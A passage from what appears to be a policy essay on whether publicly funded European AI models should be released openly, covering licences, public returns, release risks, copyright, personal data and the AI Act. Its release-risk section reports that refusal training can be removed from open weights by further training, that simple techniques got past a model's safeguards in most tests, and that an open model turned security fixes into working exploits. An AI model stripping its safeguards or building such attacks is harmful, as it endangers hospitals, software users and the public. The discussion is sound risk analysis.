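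Less than two weeks later, a senior ministry official said teams could use global open models if they showed they could also develop models themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise* also quotes an industry representative who believed all five original teams had started from Chinese designs. Naver has since built its own encoders for a smaller model, according to NAVER (2026). The independence rule thus made developers pay to redo work that was available free.

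NAVER (2025) had also announced the open-source release of the disputed model two weeks before the elimination, so developers anywhere, including in China, could download the Korean model and the Chinese component it contained.

Alibaba published Qwen without asking Korea for anything in return. A selfish government could use foreign models while keeping its own closed, but only as long as others keep publishing. Meta, which had made its Llama weights widely available, introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. If more companies do the same, a state that relies entirely on models released abroad has no protection.

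### Suppliers who can cut off access

In June 2026, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds. It lifted the controls within weeks, but Baker takes the episode as proof that decisions made outside Europe can cut off European users. Nobody can switch off a copy of a model that runs on the user's own machines. But some licences for downloadable models, including Llama's, allow the developer to revoke permission to use them.

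This argument supports having an open model, but not necessarily a European one. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year before Baker's report, and a European who has downloaded one under a permanent licence can keep using it. With a European model, there are also people nearby who know how it was made, and a better chance of getting the next version. Baker advises anyone who adopts a model that isn't developed collaboratively to prepare an exit plan.

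The argument for investing in European models does not always require openness. In May 2026, the main groups in the European Parliament called for investment in European alternatives to advanced American models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Two members mentioned Mistral AI. A closed European model could meet that demand, as long as its owner remained European and kept selling it.

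Ownership can change, however. Baker gives the example of MySQL, a widely used database from a Scandinavian company that later passed to the American company Oracle. Because the code was open, its founders could copy it and continue the project as MariaDB under an independent foundation. The project survived even after a separate company based on MariaDB struggled and was sold to a private equity firm.

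An open licence would keep the released version of a funded model available after a takeover, but the new owner could close later versions and hire away the team. Baker therefore wants publicly funded assets to carry safeguards that survive any sale or restructuring, and a designated body to set the conditions and supply tested governance rules. One such safeguard is a foundation that holds the rights. This would lower the price the founders could get for the company, so they would ask for a larger subsidy.

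### Other ways to secure a public return

A share-alike licence lets anyone use a model but requires those who distribute a modified version to release it on the same terms. This partly answers the complaint about free-riding competitors. MySQL combined such a licence with paid licences for customers that wanted to build closed products, and a model developer could do the same to keep r closer to R. But many share-alike licences apply only to distribution, so a cloud company could improve the model and sell access to it without releasing its improvements, unless the licence also covered online services.

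Delayed release gives the company a period of exclusive sales before the model becomes open. Suppose the maker of the factory model could earn €8 million of its €9 million in that period. The release requirement would then add only €1 million to the subsidy, which would be worthwhile if the older model still brought others €1.5 million. A general model, however, could have little value left after a long delay. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's project aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but those models improved so quickly that the government planned a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for more advanced ones.

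The state could instead take shares in the company or a royalty on its sales. Taxpayers would get money back, and the company wouldn't have to help its competitors. Taxpayers would gain most when a model earned far more than expected. But people who can't afford the product would still go without it. Companies would also ask for more support in advance to make up for the share they expected to lose. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates the AI Factory in Kraków, rejects the idea for start-ups. He told Interface that the centre offers an alternative to investors who demand a stake, and that it takes no share of the intellectual property its users produce.

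Finally, the state could pay for cheap access to a model without requiring the developer to release the weights. This helps people who lack the machines to run the model themselves, and the developer can still sell it elsewhere. But users can't inspect the model fully or move it to another host, and they depend on the supplier to keep the service running. The supplier may also take the subsidy for itself by raising its price. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, a subsidy for using a model can lead its developer to raise the fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. To prevent the price increase, a government would have to fix the price in the contract or run the service itself.

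## When release could do harm or break the law

A funder signs a grant or allocates computing time before the model exists, when nobody knows what it will be able to do. If the contract requires the developer to publish the weights and the finished model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, the developer must either publish the weights anyway or break the contract. The Commission's undefined "appropriate safeguards" don't resolve this conflict.

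### Why release is permanent

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, block users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone can then copy the files, pass them on and run them on a private machine.

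Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training. Recent open-weight models rarely refused requests from AISI's testers. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse, the testers tried again a few times. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it. Licences give little protection either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

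Much of the recent evidence of danger concerns hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the result. But the research institute Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

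There is less evidence on biology. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

The same abilities can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Defenders can also get help without open weights. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread.

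### What a release adds

The risk of a release is its marginal risk, meaning the additional harm it makes possible beyond the models and tools already available. If a stronger model is already free to download, a criminal gains almost nothing from a weaker one. If the existing model is equally strong but closed, a release can still add risk, because the closed model's developer can monitor and block users.

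Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026. These estimates come from different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

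Publishing a medium-sized Latvian or Slovene model that is well behind the best open models would add very little to the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals, because attackers would do better with GLM-5.3. It might add some risk where the model is unusually good, such as writing convincing fraudulent messages in a language that other models handle badly. That risk is probably small compared with the model's value to schools, public offices and companies. But a small model isn't necessarily safe, because one built for biology could be better in that field than every larger model.

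Suppose a state pays for a model more capable than any open one. Publishing it would give everyone abilities that only closed models had offered, without the safeguards. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses. If the funded model were released four months before any comparable open one, defenders would have four months less to prepare. Other developers could also build on it, which might lead to the next dangerous model sooner.

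A funder can't tell at signing which of these cases it will face, because the models available at release don't exist yet. EUROPA, for example, is planned for 2027 with about 500 billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot already has a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and plans to publish its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but EUROPA will probably be behind the best open models when it comes out, in which case releasing it would add little risk.

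Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the previous one, even as publicly available abilities grow a great deal over a year.

### A release duty with a safety exception

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, want developers to release each model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows, rather than choose between fully open and fully closed. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds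 and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness.

A funder could write this approach into a contract. The developer would submit the finished model for evaluation before publishing it. The tests would be agreed in advance, and the funder would pay for them. Evaluators should also test a version they have altered so that it no longer refuses requests, because users will soon make one.

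The contract should name the body that decides whether to release the model. The developer may want to keep the model closed for profit, and the funder may want a successful launch, so neither is well placed to judge. A national safety institute or the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could do it. A deadline would stop the body from blocking a release by doing nothing.

If the body withheld the weights, verified researchers could still apply for access, and others could use a sandbox. The grant would have to cover running and securing these services. The body would also publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and set a date to reconsider. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a good reason for withholding a model could disappear within a year.

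The developer might also be able to remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest. Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A contract could accept a modified model, but Özcan and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet know whether a determined person could restore the ability by retraining the model.

Critics can object that a safety exception lets developers keep their models closed at will. A company that would earn more by keeping its model closed has a reason to call it dangerous, and outsiders can't easily check that claim without the weights. Companies already judge these risks inconsistently. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

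To limit misuse of the exception, a body other than the developer could decide when it applies, and withholding could be made unprofitable. A company that used the exception could have to repay the part of its subsidy that compensated it for open release, and still have to publish whatever was safe. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that policymakers should judge openness separately for each component, such as weights, data and code. A developer might therefore withhold its best weights but publish its test results, much of its code and a weaker model. These terms wouldn't stop the body from being overcautious, or a government from keeping a useful model for itself, but publishing the reasons for withholding would make either easier to challenge.

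Some proposals for joint public laboratories reject automatic release. CFG's *CERN for AI*, named after the European physics laboratory, calls for an EU institution costing €30–35 billion over three years. Its work would be "open and transparent where responsible and highly secure where necessary". Most research would be in an open tier, but models that exceeded set risk thresholds would move to a secure one. Companies could still use those models remotely to build products. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* says the laboratory could also gather evidence on when lawmakers need to restrict open release.

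A later blueprint, CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, aims for a laboratory that could one day advance the world's most capable AI systems. Such a laboratory would regularly produce models more capable than the open ones. CFG proposes an independent expert board on scaling and deployment but leaves ultimate control with the member countries. A public laboratory has less to gain from secrecy than a company, although its member governments may want secrecy for strategic reasons. These plans come from the same think tank as *Beyond the Binary*, so they are not independent support for it.

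### Copyright and training data

Copyright can prevent a developer from publishing its training data even if the model is harmless. Training a language model involves copying huge numbers of copyrighted texts. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits some of this copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and data to find patterns.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research without permission if they have lawful access to them. Copyright holders can't opt out, and both groups may keep copies for research, including to verify results. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, but copyright holders can opt out and users can't keep the copies after the mining ends.

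Paul Keller, who writes on copyright policy, argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Article 3* that the research exception is enough for a university or library to build an open model. Collecting the texts, preparing them and training on them involve only copying and extraction, which Article 3 allows. The exception doesn't cover releasing the model, but release doesn't need permission if the model contains none of the works. The institution must release it as part of its public-interest mission and not sell it.

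Publishing the dataset is legally different because it makes the works themselves available to the public, which requires the copyright holders' permission. On Keller's reading, a university can therefore publish the weights of a model whose training data it must keep private.

In Techdirt's *Public AI, Built On Open Source, Is The Way Forward*, Glyn Moody combines this argument with the EU's AI Act, which spares open models some paperwork. He sees the two laws as creating a favoured category of open models built in the public interest.

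Developers with public funding are less confident. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) conducted eight interviews, mostly with European model projects. They report that all but one of the projects relying on the mining exceptions follow the stricter Article 4, although the paper's descriptions of individual projects are more mixed. The Polish project PLLUM chose Article 4 even though all its partners are research institutions, because businesses were meant to use the model. Germany's SOOFI moved from Article 3 to Article 4 for a similar reason. OpenEuroLLM believes that Article 3 covers its training but still respects opt-outs.

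A release condition can therefore reduce the data available for training. If a funder insists on a licence that allows commercial use, a cautious university may decide not to rely on the research exception and remove every work whose owner has opted out. One interviewee said that filtering out opt-outs written in ordinary language would take a significant part of the project's computing budget. Keller thinks the Commission could solve the problem by confirming that Article 3 applies. Drabczyk and Tarkowski want EU law to say explicitly that publishing weights under an open licence doesn't disqualify a research institution from the exception.

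Keller's argument also depends on the model not containing the works. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and one consortium told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that there was no definitive answer on whether models memorise such passages. If a model did store a protected text, publishing its weights might amount to distributing that text. The developer of a closed model could at least filter the text out of its answers.

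The meaning of "lawful access" is uncertain too. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era* found that institutions were unsure whether it covers subscriptions or freely available web pages. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues on principle that releasing a model openly doesn't make infringement acceptable, and would protect only genuine non-commercial research under strict conditions. A company that trains a model on a public supercomputer normally can't use Article 3.

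The HPLT project spent €6 million cleaning 50 terabytes of web text in 200 languages, but it is unclear whether it may legally share the result, so other researchers have to repeat the work. OpenEuroLLM has published training data despite this uncertainty. A contract that required every recipient to do the same would make them all take the legal risk.

A funder can avoid this by requiring developers to release the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data, and to release the data themselves only if they have the right to. The French company Pleias trains only on openly licensed texts, so it can publish everything, but it accepts that its models may be less capable.

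National laws differ as well. The team behind GAMS, a family of Slovene models, told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that Slovenian research law requires them to open-source technology built with public money. The Dutch project GPT-NL assumes that competition law forbids it from putting a publicly funded model on the market for free. The project offers a free licence for research and charges for commercial use.

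### Personal data

Training data taken from the web include names, contact details and sometimes information about people's health. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal basis to process such data, and people can often ask the developer to delete data about them. Once a dataset is public, the developer can't delete the copies that others have made.

Weights usually reveal much less, because they don't store the data as a readable collection. But a model can memorise personal details just as it can memorise a protected text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract the data from it is insignificant. A developer should therefore test whether personal data can be extracted from a model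 before publishing its weights.

### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A non-commercial licence would probably not qualify.

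Developers of open models must still have a policy for complying with copyright, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, wants the rules to be interpreted with the importance of research and open source in mind (ECS, 2025).

The exemption ends if a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, OpenEuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, took roughly a twentieth of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would take three times the threshold. EUROPA could therefore face the stricter rules, unless it trains on much less text or uses only some of its parameters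 for each token.

The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

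The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. But if a developer couldn't publish them and still reduce the risk enough to comply, a release condition without a safety exception would require the developer to break the Act.
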